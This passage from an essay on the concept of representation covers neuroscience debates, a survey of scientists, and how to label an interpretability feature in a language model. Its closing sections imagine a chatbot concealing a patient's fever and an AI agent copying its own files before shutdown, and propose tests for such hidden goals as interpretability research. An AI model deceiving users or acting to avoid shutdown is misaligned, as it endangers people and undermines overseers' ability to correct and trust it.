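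To meet the second condition, Heemskerk requires that earlier areas be able to detect the thing represented and that later areas be able to decode it. Suppose a cell fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but later cells treat anything above 50 as 50. A researcher with an electrode can tell the colours apart, but the animal can't, so the cell's content can't include the difference. But if later areas can decode a content, changing it would either disrupt recognition or require the brain to recognise faces differently.

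He derives three principles for finding cases in which content does explanatory work:

1. The study has a hypothesis about what the system itself, and not just the experimenter, can decode.
2. It describes the content in technical terms precise enough to test.
3. The representation serves a function in a capacity that connects back to the outside world, such as recognising faces.

"Shape" in Chang and Tsao's technical sense is real content by the second principle, but "face" is only a gloss because they never define it. The first principle is harder for them to meet. Heemskerk grants that Chang and Tsao mostly showed what researchers could decode, and that their claim about the brain needs further tests.

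Heemskerk's argument is strongest against the idea that scientists may choose any content that correlates with a state, and weaker on the choice that matters most for language models. The monkeys were looking at pictures, and their cells would presumably have responded to the same shapes on real faces. Limits on decoding don't show whether the cells represent the shape of a face or a shape in an image, because both reach the cells through the same pattern of light. Heemskerk could reply that this ambiguity is harmless if it makes no difference to the explanation, or he could appeal to the animal's need to recognise other animals. The second reply brings functions back, as his third principle already does.

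### What scientists mean by "representation"

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, used a survey to test whether scientists know when to use the word "representation". Of the 736 people who completed it, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read descriptions of four imaginary brain-recording studies and rated their agreement, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), that the brain's activity represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it.

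A large majority said that cognition involves representations. Yet on average, the neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity in the first study represented its stimulus. They were more willing to say that it responded to the stimulus or carried information about it. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

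It made little difference whether the activity came from one neuron or a whole area. Learning that a brain area was part of a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether people said the area represented faces. In the last study, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had expected scientists to call this a misrepresentation, but the neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree that it was one.

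This is a problem for anyone who says that function and error are part of what scientists already mean by "representation", but it isn't strong evidence against the norm claim. A single response to a house could easily be noise, and people can follow a standard without mentioning it. The sample was also self-selected. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised the survey online.

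Favela and Machery concluded that scientists should make the concept of representation more precise or stop using it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title as their study, replies that this follows only if the concept is meant to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Scientists who model traffic as a fluid would probably hesitate if a survey asked them whether traffic is a fluid. In a later *Precis* of the study, Favela and Machery also mention the option of accepting the imprecision, which can help a concept spread between disciplines. In *Where did real representations go*, Krakauer calls this a "sad fate" for such an important concept.

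In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the ambiguity as unavoidable for now. They think the concept is meant to help explain how nervous systems achieve things like perception and memory, and that nobody yet knows what form those explanations will take. Cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see spots when they press on their eyes. Scientists say the cells represent light because they connect only the response to light with vision. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa admit that some ambiguity does harm, for instance when researchers use the word "representation" only to gain professional advantage. A reader of their post asks how scientists will recognise success if they can't yet describe the goal.

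### Three labels for one feature

A researcher can compare labels for the bridge feature without settling what representation is, by asking what each would lead her to expect.

| Test | "The bridge" | "Text about the bridge" | "San Francisco landmarks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a photograph of the bridge with no caption | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Show a page about Alcatraz that doesn't mention the bridge | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
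| Amplify the feature and ask for sights to see in the city | The bridge | The bridge | Alcatraz too |
| Amplify the feature and ask whether anyone has mentioned a bridge | No | Yes | No |

The feature's response to pictures counts against the label "text about the bridge", but someone could widen the label to "text or pictures of the bridge". The last test would still help, because if the amplified model wrongly reports that somebody has mentioned a bridge, the feature probably records what is in the input. This assumes, a little charitably, that "mentioned" has its usual meaning in the model's report.

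None of the labels would lead anyone to expect the model to say that it *was* the bridge. Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum may cause effects that it never has in ordinary use, so a smaller increase would be a better test.

The best label may also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. Suppose 1,000 passages activate the feature, 200 of them strongly. Of the 200, 190 are about the bridge and 10 are about other San Francisco landmarks. Of the 800 that activate it weakly, 240 are about the bridge, 480 are about other landmarks and 80 are about neither. "San Francisco landmarks" covers 920 of the 1,000 passages, while "the bridge" covers only 430. But "the bridge" is the better label for a researcher who wants to know what activates the feature strongly, since only 10 of the 490 passages about other landmarks activate it strongly.

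This looks like Egan's point that the scientist's purpose determines the label. A critic can fairly reply that the researcher can avoid choosing a label by reporting that the bridge activates the feature strongly and other landmarks activate it weakly. This suggests that some disputes over labels arise because people want short labels. But the longer description still leaves open whether the feature represents the bridge or depictions of it. A travel company that used the model might prefer to say that it represents the bridge, by the reasoning behind deployment functions.

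By Heemskerk's principles, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is probably still a gloss. Amplifying the feature gives evidence about what later layers can use, but the label is an ordinary name without a technical definition. It is also unclear whether a model that only answers questions has a capacity that connects back to the bridge.

### False beliefs and hidden goals without a correct label

If no label for the feature is correct, an engineer who wants a model to stop mentioning the bridge loses very little. She needs to know what happens when she suppresses the feature, and she can test that under any label.

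A claim that a model has a false belief is different, because whether a belief is false depends on its content. We could call the low fever state behind the clinic chatbot's bad advice a false belief about the patient or an accurate record of the raters' opinions. If both are glosses, the clinic still has good reason to fix the chatbot, because the advice is dangerous. But it can't claim to have also found a mistake inside the model.

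The distinction between lying and error also seems at risk, though we can still draw much of it from what the model would do. A mistaken chatbot should change its advice when it learns the thermometer reading. A chatbot that knows about the fever and conceals it would learn nothing new from the reading, and should be more likely to tell the truth when it has no reason to deceive. Neither test is conclusive. A mistaken but stubborn chatbot, for example, may distrust the thermometer.

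Researchers can run more tests when a feature might reflect a hidden goal. Suppose an AI agent copies its own files shortly before a scheduled shutdown, and a certain feature is active as it does so. Researchers might label the feature "avoiding shutdown", "stories about machines that avoid shutdown" or "finishing the task". They could tell the agent that another system has already finished the task, ask it to write a story about a machine facing shutdown, or block the copying and see whether it finds another way to keep running. If it keeps trying other ways to keep running after its task is complete, "avoiding shutdown" is the best explanation, and its developers should worry whether or not they regard the label as a gloss. They should also check that the feature recurs in a second autoencoder. The feature alone would not show that the agent wants to avoid shutdown, because the concept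 of shutdown could also be active in a system that wants to be shut down, as Chalmers pointed out about concepts in general.

Before anyone has run such tests, the freedom to choose a label is risky. A company could describe the feature as about stories while its critics described it as a goal, and both labels might fit the evidence so far. Under the norms of good explanation, neither side can settle for that, because the labels imply different predictions about what the agent will do next. If two labels implied the same predictions in every possible test, choosing between them would not help anyone predict or prevent the agent's actions, but it could still affect whether people called the agent deceptive.
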